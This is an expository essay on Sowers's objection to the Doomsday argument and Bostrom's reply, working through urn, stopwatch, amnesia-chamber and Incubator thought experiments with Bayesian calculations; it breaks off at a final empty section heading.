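# Sowers's objection to the Doomsday argument and Bostrom's reply

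## The Doomsday argument and the assumption behind it

The Doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about human extinction. It takes a person's place in the order of all human births as evidence that relatively few humans will ever live. In *The Demise of the Doomsday Argument* (2002), George F. Sowers Jr. objected that birth order depends on the date, so nobody's place in it is a random sample of all humans. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that the argument never needed a real random sample and is inconclusive for a different reason.

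The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. John Leslie, a philosopher, heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, put it into print in 1989 and went on to defend it in a book and more than a dozen papers, as Bostrom recounts in his chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002). The comparison with balls in an urn, which most authors now use to explain the idea, is Leslie's too, according to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*

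### Two urns

Bostrom (1996), *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, gives this version of the urn case. There are two urns, one with ten balls and the other with a million, and the balls in each are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. You can't tell from the outside which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. How confident should you be that the left urn holds only ten balls?

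A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Before the draw you have no reason to favour either answer, so your credence in each is 1/2; this starting value is the prior. The draw then brings in the likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. With ten balls in the urn, number 7 had a chance of 1/10. With a million, it had a chance of 1/1,000,000. You want to know something else, namely how probable the ten-ball hypothesis is now that number 7 has turned up, and Bayes' theorem gets you there from the prior and the likelihoods:

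P(ten balls | number 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) = 100,000/100,001 ≈ 0.99999

Drawing a 7 favors the small urn because a 7 is far more probable if the urn is small than if it is large. People sometimes object that every particular number is improbable in a large urn, so a 7 is unremarkable. Bostrom agrees that the improbability alone proves nothing, but the comparison between the two hypotheses still holds. It holds even if we ignore the exact number and use only the fact that it is ten or lower. That fact has probability 1 if the urn is small and 10/1,000,000 if it is large, so the ratio is still 100,000 to 1. The draw was informative because a number above ten was possible and would have proved that the urn was the large one.

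### From balls to people

In the Doomsday argument, two possible human histories replace the urns. On the first hypothesis, FEW, the total number of humans who will ever live is 200 billion. On the second, MANY, it is 200 trillion, perhaps because our descendants settle other planets. Your number is your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births, which the papers in this debate put at about 60 billion.

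That figure now looks low, since PRB's *How many people have ever lived on Earth* estimates roughly 117 billion births so far. The correction makes no difference for totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, because either birth rank is possible under both hypotheses. It does matter when FEW is smaller. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, sets FEW at 100 billion, which humanity has already passed if PRB is right.

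Nobody reached into a container and drew you out of it, so the step from balls to people needs a principle of its own. Bostrom calls it the Self-Sampling Assumption, or SSA: one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers in one's reference class. Bostrom writes it as a rule for prior credences:

Cr(I have P | a fraction p of my reference class has P) = p

Here Cr stands for credence, the vertical bar means "given that", and P can be any property. If 90 percent of the class have P and you know nothing else that bears on whether you have it, your credence that you have P should be 0.9.

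In *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom motivates the rule with a universe of a hundred cubicles, each containing one person. Ninety cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. Everyone has to bet on the colour of their own cubicle without seeing it. If they all follow SSA and bet on blue, ninety win, but if they all toss a coin, about fifty do. That is a decent reason to accept SSA for cubicles but a weaker one for FEW and MANY, because the cubicles hold a hundred people whatever the right answer is, whereas FEW and MANY differ in how many observers there are to sample from.

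The reference class is the set of observers among whom one reasons as if randomly placed. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe it more broadly as the set of things of which a particular thing can count as representative. These things need not have minds, so one could study rocks in the same way.

It is much less obvious which class a human being should use. Leslie thought that one could choose more or less freely, as long as one adjusted the priors to suit. Bostrom's chapter argues against this with an example. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at exactly the same time as the human species, and your credence that this happens before 2100 is 25 percent. You can run the Doomsday argument on all humans, or on only those who know about Crick and Watson. The narrower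 class began in the 1950s, so your position in it is quite different, and you end up with two incompatible credences in the same event despite starting from the same prior. At most one class can be right for a given application, and the argument itself does not determine which.

For now, we can assume that the class consists of all humans, past and future. If FEW is true, one person in 200 billion has your birth rank, so by SSA the likelihood of FEW is 1/200 billion. The likelihood of MANY is 1/200 trillion. In general, the likelihood is 1/N, where N is the total number of humans.

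The easiest way to finish the calculation is to put Bayes' theorem in terms of odds, a form that Carter used in a 1983 paper on anthropic reasoning:

P(FEW | rank) / P(MANY | rank) = [P(rank | FEW) / P(rank | MANY)] × [P(FEW) / P(MANY)]

Considering your birth rank multiplies the odds in favour of FEW, whatever they were before, by the ratio of the likelihoods. That ratio is 200 trillion divided by 200 billion, which is 1,000.

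With a prior of 0.5 for FEW, even odds become 1,000 to 1, and the credence in FEW rises to 0.999. Monton (2002) starts from a more optimistic prior of 0.05 in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*. Odds of 1 to 19 then become 1,000 to 19, and the credence in FEW still rises to 0.98.

| Prior credence in FEW | Prior odds, FEW to MANY | Odds after birth rank | New credence in FEW |
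|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 19 | 1,000 to 19 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 999 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 1 to 999,999 | 1,000 to 999,999 | 0.001 |

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. A person alive now has a birth rank of about 60 billion, which is possible under both FEW and MANY.
2. That person should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in their reference class (the Self-Sampling Assumption).
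3. The reference class contains every human who will ever live, including those not yet born.
4. Before birth rank comes in, the person's credences in FEW and MANY are the ones that ordinary evidence about war, disease, asteroids and so on supports. Both are above zero, and the mere fact that the person exists does not alter them.
5. The person should update by Bayes' theorem on all relevant evidence, and birth rank is part of that evidence.

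Therefore the person's credence in FEW should be higher, and their credence in MANY lower, than ordinary evidence alone would make it.

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic that connects the premises to the conclusion. In his chapter, Bostrom treats the use of SSA to justify the likelihoods (premises 2 and 3) as the crucial step. Sowers disputes premise 2, while Bostrom doubts premise 3. Critics including Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, also dispute the last clause of premise 4.

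Premise 5 can look strange, because nobody learns their birth rank as new information. You knew roughly when you were born long before you heard of the Doomsday argument. Bostrom answers that when you learned a fact does not matter if you have never worked out what follows from it.

His later chapter describes a Mr. Simpson, who draws ball number 7 and insists that the chance he drew it from the small urn is still 50 percent. Simpson accepts Bayes' theorem but denies that a 7 had a one-in-ten chance of coming out of the ten-ball urn. If he admits that he would have put that chance at one in ten while the ball was still hidden in his hand, he has committed himself to a 99.999 percent probability for the small urn, even though he now rejects that figure.

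Doing the same to someone who doubts the Doomsday argument is harder. One would have to describe a situation in which the doubter knows everything relevant that they know now except their birth rank, and in which they agree that SSA gives the right probabilities. In the chapter, Bostrom finds it unclear whether such a situation exists. He considers one with a million alien species similar to our own, so that you cannot tell your birth rank among all observers. It fails because you would still know your rank within the human species. He concludes that a doubter can reasonably remain unconvinced on this point until somebody supplies a better case or a different argument.

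### How large the shift is

The argument changes your credence, so the result depends on your prior. Someone who starts with a one-in-a-million credence in FEW ends at about one in a thousand, as the table shows, and can still expect a long future. Olum notes that unless the prior is around one in a thousand or lower, the calculation makes FEW close to certain. Leslie himself put the risk of extinction within 200 years at about 5 percent on ordinary evidence, yet according to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), he gave humanity a 70 percent chance of colonising the galaxy. This is much more optimistic than a 0.98 credence in FEW. Leslie also believed that the argument is much weaker if the future is not yet determined, but Bostrom rejects this concession.

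The factor of 1,000 depends on the two totals chosen for the example, and a realistic prior would cover many more possibilities. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, two critics of the argument, tried 2,048 equally probable hypotheses, with totals from one billion to 2,048 billion humans. They took the result to show that the prior far outweighs the evidence. Bostrom pointed out that, in their example, taking birth rank into account cuts the expected total by nearly half, to 562 billion. That is a large effect, though far weaker than the near-certainty of the two-hypothesis version.

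The size of the shift also depends on which quantity is uncertain. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives a calculation in which the unknown is x, the proportion of human-like species that die out early. These species end at 200 billion members, while the rest reach 200 trillion. The share of all members of human-like species who are among the first 200 billion of their kind is 1/(1000 − 999x), and the paper uses this share as the likelihood of each value of x. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the credence that our species will end early rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. The standard calculation raises it from 0.5 to 0.999. Priors that favour values of x near 0 or 1 bring the result closer to the standard one.

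These calculations estimate N, the total number of births, but not a date, because births can be spread over any length of time. On PRB's count, FEW leaves room for about 83 billion more people. At roughly the present rate of 130 million births a year, that would last about 640 years, and at ten million a year it would last 8,300. "Doom" need not mean extinction either, since Bostrom's chapter allows that the total for humans might be small because our descendants had changed so much that they no longer belonged to our reference class.

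Richard Gott's 1993 argument is different because it infers how long a thing will last from how long it has already lasted, without a prior. According to Olum, a human past of 200,000 years gives a 95 percent chance of a future between 5,100 and 7.8 million years long. Popular accounts often conflate the two arguments under one name. In *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, Bischoff (2026) uses the name "doomsday argument" for a calculation that does set a limit, with 95 percent certainty that humans have at most 17,100 years left. Bostrom's chapter rejects Gott's method because it ignores everything else one might know. For example, a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has a truck full of explosives should not estimate its future from its age.

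## Sowers's objection: birth rank is fixed by time

Sowers rejects the second premise, that you should reason as if you were a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. In the two-urn case, the ball was a random sample because you drew it blindly from an urn that already held every number. Sowers argues that nobody could draw a birth rank that way. Bostrom quotes the main passages of Sowers's paper, and their argument is roughly as follows.

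1. The probability shift in the urn case depends on the ball's being a random sample.
2. A sample is random only if "all results are equally probable at any time a sample is taken".
3. People receive their birth ranks in order, so at any given time only one rank is possible.
4. Therefore a birth rank is not a random sample of all the ranks there will ever be.
5. Therefore the urn case gives no reason to shift one's credence towards FEW.

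Premise 3 is hard to deny. A Roman senator had no chance of having your birth rank, and neither does a baby born tomorrow. Sowers illustrates this with small numbers. When a seven can come up, a four no longer can, and a ten can't yet.

Even if all five steps are right, they show only that the analogy fails. A sample doesn't have to be random to be evidence. If an assistant always handed you the highest-numbered ball in the urn, that ball would not be a random sample, but if it were numbered 10, you would know you had the small urn. So Sowers also has to show that numbers handed out in order of time don't change the odds, and he offers two thought experiments to argue this.

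### The stopwatch

Franceschi quotes the first of them in full. There are two urns as before, but the balls are blank. You pick an urn and start a stopwatch. Each minute you take out a ball, write the next number on it and set it aside. You stop after an arbitrary time, and the last ball you marked is number 7. Sowers holds that there is no probability shift, because this result is equally likely with either urn.

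It is worth checking why. Let q(7) be the probability that you stop after exactly seven minutes, and assume that the contents of the urn have no influence on when you stop. Perhaps you stop when the phone rings. Then

P(last ball is 7 | ten balls) = q(7)

P(last ball is 7 | a million balls) = q(7)

If q(7) is 1/20, both likelihoods are 1/20. Their ratio is 1, compared with 100,000 in the random draw, so the odds don't change, whether they started even or at 1 to 19.

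A low mark doesn't count for the small urn here as it did in the random draw, even though a mark above ten is still possible and would prove that the urn is large. This is because the stopwatch case has an extra outcome. If the watch runs past ten minutes, you either write an 11 or reach into an empty urn. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it runs that long. With even priors, you then have a 15 percent chance of proving that the urn is large and a 15 percent chance of proving that it is small. These balance, so the remaining 70 percent, in which you stop at ten or earlier, can leave the odds unchanged. The random draw has no empty-urn outcome, so all the evidence for the small urn has to come from the low numbers.

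Human history does not fit the thought experiment exactly, because the empty urn corresponds to a date after extinction, when nobody is left to look at the watch. How much this matters depends on how one models the case. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (Adams 2007) reduces Sowers's thought experiment to a probability model that Dennis Dieks had already published.

Franceschi argues against premise 2 with a device that looks just like the stopwatch case from the outside. An urn contains either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls, depending on a coin toss. The device secretly draws one ball at random, then ejects the balls in order from number 1, one a second, until it reaches the number it drew. You watch it stop after ball 5. The chance of drawing ball 5 is 1/10 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1/1,000 if it holds 1,000, so even odds become 100 to 1 and your credence that it holds 10 should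 be 0.99. Yet at the fifth second the only ball that could come out was number 5. A number can depend on the time and still be the result of a random draw, so premise 2 is too strong as it stands.

What separates this device from the stopwatch is the way in which the stopping time comes about. A variant in Franceschi's 2002 draft makes the difference easier to see. Here the device makes a new draw before each ejection, from the balls it has not yet ejected, and stops if it happens to draw the lowest of them. With ten balls in the urn, the chance of stopping is 1/10 at the first step, 1/9 at the second if it gets that far, then 1/8. With a thousand balls it is 1/1,000, then 1/999, then 1/998. Multiply the chances through, and the probability of stopping at exactly ball 5 comes out at 1/10 or 1/1,000 again:

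P(stop at 5 | ten balls) = 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 1/10

At every step, the chance of stopping depends on how many balls are still inside. Your birth rank would be random in this physical sense only if your place in history depended on how many people were still to come. Franceschi grants in a draft that there is no evidence of any such selection, before the first human or since. Sowers can therefore give up premise 2 and keep the stopwatch example. He only needs the claim that the total number of humans has no influence on when you live.

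### The boss

The other thought experiment leads to the same answer for a different reason. Your boss asks you to find out whether an urn contains ten balls or a million. You start taking balls out and counting them, but when your boss comes back for an answer a minute or two later, you have counted only seven. According to Sowers, you can say only that the urn holds at least seven balls. In the same way, he thinks, we can say only that at least 60 billion people will ever have been born.

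FEW and MANY both entail this, as long as FEW puts the total above 60 billion. When a hypothesis entails the evidence, the evidence has a probability of one on that hypothesis:

P(at least seven balls | ten balls) = 1

P(at least seven balls | a million balls) = 1

The ratio is 1 and there is no shift.

The stopwatch and boss cases rest on different evidence. In the stopwatch case, you use the exact result, a last ball marked 7. That result may be quite improbable, but the odds don't change because it is equally improbable for both urns. In the boss case, you use only the fact that there are at least seven balls, which is certain for either urn. The stopwatch answer would change if the urn's contents affected the stopping time, but the boss answer would be the same whatever the process was.

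That ought to make us suspicious of it. In the random draw from a numbered urn, drawing a 7 also proves that the urn holds at least seven balls. If you kept only that fact, the odds would stay even there too, but they should move to 100,000 to 1. Discarding the exact number is plainly a mistake in the random draw, so Sowers needs a reason why it does no harm in the case of birth rank.

Sowers's reason is that, in the Doomsday situation, "my rank is n" is equivalent to "there are at least n persons who will ever have existed". He seems to think of a birth rank as like the reading on a counter, which tells whoever looks at it only how far the count has got. If the two statements were equivalent, they would have the same likelihood, which would be one under both FEW and MANY. Bostrom denies the equivalence because the statement about the total can be true even when your rank is not n.

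There is a better argument for a likelihood of one. If you already know that the watch stopped after seven minutes, a last mark of 7 is certain whichever urn you chose. Similarly, if you know today's date and how many births there have been so far, FEW and MANY both imply that a person born today has a rank of about 60 billion. This may be the best way to understand the claim that birth rank adds nothing once we know the date. But it leaves open whether living at this date, and not some later one, is itself evidence for FEW. Franceschi's 2002 draft assigns likelihoods of one to stopwatch-type machines without mentioning that this is right only if you know the stopping time in advance.

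### Tokens and the unborn

Before Sowers, the critic William Eckhardt had also replaced the urn with a process that runs in time. In the 1990s he described a machine he called the consecutive token dispenser. On each trial it ejects numbered tokens in order, one a minute, and stops after either 50 tokens (early doom) or 100 (late doom).

Suppose you walk past at minute 30 and take the token that comes out. It is numbered 30 in both kinds of trial, so you learn nothing from it about when the machine will stop. If you had instead waited until the machine stopped and picked a token at random from the whole run, the probability of getting number 30 would have been 1/50 in a short run and 1/100 in a long one, so getting it would have moved the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of early doom. Eckhardt holds that our situation is like taking the token at minute 30.

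Sowers's version is a little closer to human births, because his balls are blank until they come out, just as people have no birth rank before they are born. Franceschi points out in his draft that both machines run at a steady rate while people are born at irregular intervals, but he adds that irregular machines would work just as well. With the stopwatch, for instance, the calculation depends only on how many balls you have taken out when you stop.

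Eckhardt (1997) also asked, in *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday*, how a random selection of ranks could "give the appropriate weight to unborn members of the population" (quoted in Franceschi). Franceschi illustrates the objection with another urn. It holds ten balls when you draw, and you get number 5. Afterwards, if a coin has landed heads, somebody adds 990 more. Your chance of drawing a 5 was 1/10 whether or not more balls were going to be added, so you can't learn anything about the final number of balls from the draw.

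Franceschi accepts the urn with late additions as a serious rival to the ordinary urn, but he rejects the dispenser. In the urn with late additions, you still draw at random, but you could never have drawn number 500. The corresponding claim about humans is that you can count as a sample only of the people born so far. This denies premise 3 of the Doomsday argument, that the reference class includes the unborn. The dispenser objection is instead to the idea of sampling itself.

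### Does anything assign people to times?

In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), Sober asks what justifies Leslie's sampling assumption. No process picked his place in history at random from those of all humans who will ever exist. If the assumption is false, Sober sees no reason to assign probabilities as if it were true.

One possible reason is the Principle of Indifference, the rule that you should give possibilities equal probabilities when you have no evidence to choose between them. Sober rejects it, and the two best-known doomsday arguments show the problem. Gott spreads the probability evenly over the years of the human race's existence, while Leslie spreads it evenly over people. Because far more people have lived in some centuries than in others, the two can't both be right, and you can't choose between them on the basis of ignorance alone.

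Leslie had already answered a complaint of this type. He agreed that no deity draws souls from an urn and puts them into bodies, but said that imagining an urn is useful in many calculations about things that involve no urn. In one example, Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, and Jim has had twenty accidents while Mike has had none. To judge whether they are equally good drivers, you can imagine an urn with one ball for each of them and draw twenty times, putting the ball back each time. The chance of drawing Jim's ball every time is about one in a million, so they probably aren't equally good. In another example, an arrow hits you while you are walking on a small island. To judge whether somebody aimed it at you, you can imagine drawing one square foot of the island from an urn that contains them all.

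Sober replies that he accepts urn models, but that they must represent an underlying chance process. Jim and Mike each have some propensity to crash, and an archer either aims or shoots at random. We use the urn to work out which propensities are the real ones. For the Doomsday argument, he can find nothing with a propensity to assign people to dates. This seems a fair answer to Leslie's two examples. Whether it defeats the Doomsday argument depends on whether probabilities of this kind have to describe a physical process.

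Sober also claims that the sampling assumption is false as well as unsupported, and that its predictions can be tested. The ideal test would use several species, all about 200,000 years old and still alive, to which he had belonged at different times. On his reading of Leslie, the species he joined earlier should die out earlier. Nobody can run that test, so Sober substitutes organisations. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, then an orchestra, a sailing club and, in maturity, the American Philosophical Association. If they are all equally old, the numismatic association should fold before the philosophical one, and the same pattern should hold for the cities people visit and the magazines they read. Sober has no data on this, but he thinks it obvious that there is no such tendency.

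He is surely right about the organisations, but Leslie's assumption does not predict the pattern. Suppose two organisations are both 50 years old, and each will last either 100 years in total or 1,000. If your year of joining is a random year from the organisation's whole existence, then joining one of them in its tenth year had a probability of 1/100 or 1/1,000, which favours the shorter life by 10 to 1. Joining the other in its fortieth year had the same two probabilities, so the ratio is again 10 to 1, and the order in which you joined makes no difference.

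Sober bases his prediction on the fact that a random moment in a short history falls, on average, earlier than one in a long history. But this is true only because a long history has later moments, and his test excludes those by requiring that he has already joined each organisation and that it still exists. The assumption does imply that every organisation you have joined will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests, whenever you joined it. That would be much harder to check, because Leslie lets the other evidence set the prior.

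Sober's test of Gott's method is better, because Gott uses no prior, which commits him to definite frequencies. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969. Gott's assumption implies that one in forty repressive regimes of that age will last at least 1,950 more years, and Sober bets that the true figure is far lower.

Sober also describes how the date you joined an organisation could be evidence about when it will end. Joining might start a time bomb that later destroys the organisation, or the joining and the bomb might have a common cause. If all the bombs have the same average delay, the organisations you joined first will tend to end first. Infection can work like this. If a person with AIDS has unprotected sex with one partner and later with another, that is weak evidence that the earlier partner will die sooner. For your birth date to be evidence about when the human race will go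 extinct, your birth would have to help cause the extinction or share a cause with it. Sober knows of no evidence for either, and he concludes that the date of doomsday is independent of when he exists, except that it can't come before him.

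## Bostrom's reply: no real sampling is needed

Bostrom agrees with Sowers that no physical process assigned birth ranks at random. That would take something like a "time-traveling quantum stork", and he thinks the Doomsday argument would never have caused so much debate if it had depended on anything so silly. Random sampling is only a metaphor in the argument. The Self-Sampling Assumption is a rule for how confident to be about your own position, given how many people occupy each position, and not a description of how anyone got there.

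A critic therefore has to show that SSA gives credences you wouldn't accept on reflection, which would defeat the Doomsday argument without any theory of random sampling. If you would accept those credences, it doesn't matter that no lottery took place. Sowers's point that only one birth rank is possible at a given time could be true either way.

Bostrom wrote the reply for *Mind*, which had published Sowers's paper and which he calls "this journal", but the reply seems never to have appeared there. The version on his website is an undated preprint, and his online list of papers on the subject includes journal details for most of the other papers but not for this one. *Mind* printed a reply to Sowers by Adams in 2007. Adams denies that Sowers's thought experiment shows that a living person is not a random sample, but he leaves the Doomsday argument itself unresolved.

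### Credence without a lottery

Suppose that x percent of the population carry a sequence, S, in their "junk" DNA. S has no effect that anyone could notice without a genetic test, and no known connection with any noticeable trait. Unless a laboratory has sequenced your DNA, your credence that you carry S should be x percent.

Bostrom uses this example to address the worry that people can't be treated like balls in an urn because they are not interchangeable. One person has an itchy nose, for instance, and another an aching knee. The carriers of S also have different experiences from everyone else, because all people do, but you can't use these differences to judge whether you carry S unless you can connect them with it.

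The example only partly answers Sober, who held that an urn model needs a real chance process behind it. Heredity involves plenty of chance, so he could say the x percent comes from there. Bostrom has a better case in his chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), where he returns to the hundred people in ninety blue cells and ten red ones. He says they may have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, or the laws of nature may dictate who is where. If they can't work out their own colour from this, he thinks they should still be 90 percent confident of blue. Nobody in that world has a propensity to end up in one cell or another, so anyone who finds 90 percent sensible has to give up Sober's rule.

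The chapter also explains why the figure should be exactly 90 percent. All the prisoners have the same evidence, so they should have the same credence, and any other figure would expose them to bets they are certain to lose as a group. If they were 80 percent confident, each would think $80 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the prisoner's cell is blue. An outsider who bought a ticket from every prisoner would pay $8,000 and collect $9,000.

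This kind of argument works only because outcomes can show that a credence is bad, so Bostrom can't dismiss Sober's test with the organisations just by saying that SSA is about credences.

### When the boss comes back

Bostrom's first detailed criticism concerns the boss case, in which you have counted seven balls when your boss returns for an answer. The count depends on how long the boss stays away. Suppose you take out the first ball immediately and another every ten seconds, and the boss is equally likely to return at any moment in the next ten minutes. If the urn holds ten balls, you finish after a minute and a half and then wait. The boss has an 85 percent chance of finding you with a count of ten, but only a 1/60 chance of finding you with any particular count from one to nine.

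If human history worked like this, Bostrom points out, you should start with a surprisingly high credence that you are the very last human. Sowers obviously doesn't want that conclusion. Bostrom removes the anomaly by stipulating that every count up to the total in the urn is equally likely:

P(count is 7 | ten balls) = 1/10

P(count is 7 | a million balls) = 1/1,000,000

The odds then move to 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small urn, as they did in the random draw, even though you still take the balls out one after another.

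This does little to weaken Sowers's objection, because the count was seven, not ten. With the ten-minute window, a count of seven has a probability of 1/60 for either urn, so the odds don't change. The repaired version also needs a boss who knows what is in the urn, because the boss must always return within 100 seconds if the urn is small but may stay away for nearly four months if it is large.

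Franceschi's device works in the same way. It secretly draws a ball, then ejects the balls in order until it reaches that one. He notes that even if you watched ball 60,000,000,000 come out straight after ball 59,999,999,999, you should still shift towards the smaller total. Both cases show that time order alone doesn't rule out a shift, though nothing suggests that human births work like this.

### The amnesia chamber

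The second criticism doesn't need any process. In a thought experiment that Bostrom takes from Leslie, you are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank, but you know that the total number of humans will be either 200 billion (FEW) or 200 trillion (MANY). To explain how you could know this, Bostrom imagines a huge fusion bomb at the centre of the Earth, which a random mechanism has set to go off after either 200 billion or 200 trillion births.

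Somebody is about to tell you whether your rank is above 200 billion. If it is, MANY is certain, so learning that it isn't must raise your credence in FEW. If you thought the news could lower your credence in FEW but never raise it, you should lower it now, before you hear anything.

Let e be the statement that your rank is 200 billion or lower. Bayes' theorem gives

Cr(MANY | e) / Cr(FEW | e) = [Cr(e | MANY) / Cr(e | FEW)] × [Cr(MANY) / Cr(FEW)]

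FEW entails e, so Cr(e | FEW) is 1. If MANY is true, you might be one of the later people, so Cr(e | MANY) is less than 1. Therefore

Cr(MANY | e) / Cr(FEW | e) < Cr(MANY) / Cr(FEW)

The inequality holds without SSA, as long as you have some doubt about whether you would be among the first 200 billion if MANY were true. But it doesn't determine the size of the shift. If you set Cr(e | MANY) at 0.9, your credence in FEW rises only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Under SSA, Cr(e | MANY) is 1/1,000, which raises it to 0.999, as in the standard calculation.

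According to Bostrom, Sowers avoids the shift by setting Cr(e | MANY) at 1, which makes the two sides equal. This is hard to defend in the chamber, because it means that, supposing MANY is true, you give zero credence to being one of the 199.8 trillion people who come after the first 200 billion. Bayesian updating cannot raise a credence of zero, so no evidence could persuade you that you were one of them. You would also be willing to bet any amount against being one of them.

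Sowers justified the value of 1 by treating "your rank is n" as equivalent to "there are at least n people in total". The first statement is logically stronger, because it entails the second but doesn't follow from it. In the chamber, you are certain that at least 60 billion people will have existed, because this is true under both FEW and MANY, but you have no idea whether your own rank is 60 billion. Bostrom gives a simpler example: at least one person has existed, but he is not the first.

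### The Incubator

Bostrom's third criticism targets the intuition behind Sowers's paper, that you can't sample across time when only one result is possible at each moment. Leslie had already described a case in which this restriction makes no difference. In his experiment, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand people receive them several centuries later. You have one of the emeralds but don't know which century you live in. You should bet on the later century, because if everyone with an emerald does so, five thousand people win and three lose. Nobody in the earlier century could have received one of the later emeralds, but that is no reason to change your bet.

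The emerald experiment always has 5,003 participants. The Incubator is closer to the Doomsday argument because the number of people depends on which hypothesis is true. A dungeon has 100 cells, numbered on the outside. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one person in each of the first ten cells, and if it lands heads, one in each of the hundred. They learn their cell numbers only after half a day, and the machine kills them at the end of the day. Nobody else exists, and everyone in the dungeon knows all this.

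In the morning, your credence in tails should be 1/2, according to Bostrom. You are certain to be in cells 1 to 10 if the coin fell tails, and by SSA you have a 1/10 chance of being there if it fell heads. If you then learn that you are in one of those ten cells, Bayes' theorem gives

Cr(tails | cells 1 to 10) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

Using the exact cell number gives the same answer. The probability of being in cell 7 is 1/10 given tails and 1/100 given heads, so the ratio is still 10 to 1.

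In the other version, the machine creates one person a day, in cell 1 on the first day, cell 2 on the second, and so on. Each person learns their cell number halfway through the day and dies at the end of it. The machine stops after ten days if the coin fell tails and after a hundred if it fell heads. Only one cell is possible on any given day, which is what Sowers objected to.

Bostrom argues that both versions should have the same answer, and he considers either 10/11 or 1/2 reasonable. The day number always matches the cell number, but in the morning you know neither, so you can't use one to find the other. Calling the day "today" doesn't help, just as calling a cell "this one" doesn't help someone in the first version.

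Bostrom suggests that Sowers might tell anyone alive in the first ten days to be certain, even in the morning, that they would be in cells 1 to 10 if the coin had landed heads. But nobody could follow this advice, because someone who wakes up on day 63 has the same evidence as someone who wakes up on day 7. If all hundred people were certain of having a low cell number, ninety would be wrong.

Mark Greenberg, who reviewed Leslie's book for the *London Review of Books*, similarly objected that we are necessarily alive when we consider our position in history, so the selection pool can't include anyone who is not alive now. Bostrom replies in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001) that you must be alive when you think about your position in history, but you can still be wrong about what time that is. In his chapter *Invalid Objections Against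 the Doomsday Argument* (2002), he adds that if you can't tell which of several observers you are, leaving some of them out of your reference class means giving zero credence to being any of those you left out.

The two versions of the Incubator are a problem only for someone who accepts 10/11 in the first version. Bostrom presumes that Sowers would accept it, because everyone in that version exists at the same time. But Bostrom deliberately leaves open whether the machine put people in cells at random, so a critic who insists on real sampling could reject 10/11 in both versions. That would be consistent, but the critic would then have to say what credence, if not 1/100, someone should have in being in cell 7 given heads.

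### People who already know their rank

We are like the people in the Incubator after they have learned their cell numbers. We know the date and roughly how many people came before us, and we never went through a stage of not knowing. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, accepts that if SSA applied only until you discovered your position, it would give the Doomsday argument no support. He answers that a ball drawn at random is still a random sample after you have looked at its number. If it stopped being one, you could learn nothing about the urn from it.

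This comparison is weaker than it looks. The ball is still a random sample after you look at it because of how you drew it. Bostrom concedes that nothing comparable makes people random samples, so he can rely only on the conditional credences they had, or would have had, before they knew their position. The people in the Incubator actually had such credences that same morning, whereas in our case they are the credences of an imaginary person with amnesia.

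Bostrom argues that this makes no difference, because someone who leaves the amnesia chamber and learns their rank has the same evidence we have. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, questions whether amnesia is the right starting point for a prior, and asks how much we should imagine forgetting if it is. Someone who remembers living in a city on Earth is in a very different situation from someone who can't rule out being a hunter-gatherer or a computer mind in space.

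How much you are assumed to have forgotten affects the calculation. Suppose that, if MANY is true, nearly all of the later people live in space. If you remember your city, you can already tell that your rank is probably low, so learning your rank will hardly change your credence in FEW. Bostrom could reply that remembering the city should already have raised that credence. But then the prior must belong to someone who has forgotten even the city, and the people who estimate the risk of war or an asteroid strike have forgotten nothing. Bostrom uses their estimates anyway, because he thinks these people haven't yet taken account of what their place in history implies.

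Bostrom has a better example of how SSA can apply to people who have always known who they are. Suppose you are Swedish and don't know whether Sweden or the United States has more people. Being Swedish is some evidence that Sweden is the larger country, and knowing your job, passport details and whole genome doesn't weaken it. The rule works well, though it sounds odd. If one country has 10 million people and the other 330 million, and everyone bets that their own is the larger, 330 million people win and 10 million lose, and none of them has to forget their nationality first.

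In that example there are 340 million people whichever country is larger. The bets turn out differently when the number of people depends on the answer, as it does in the Incubator. If the Incubator ran a thousand times, about 500 tosses would land tails and put 5,000 people in cells 1 to 10. The 500 or so heads would put another 5,000 people in those cells and 45,000 in the rest. So half of the people who learned that they were in cells 1 to 10 would exist because of tails, rather than the 10/11 that SSA gives. Bostrom accepts in his 1996 paper that the odds change when other people exist whatever the outcome, but the Incubator case stipulates that nobody exists outside the dungeon. The figure of 10/11 therefore has to rest on SSA itself, without the long run of winning bets that supported the rule for the blue and red cells.

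## Two other ways to resist the conclusion

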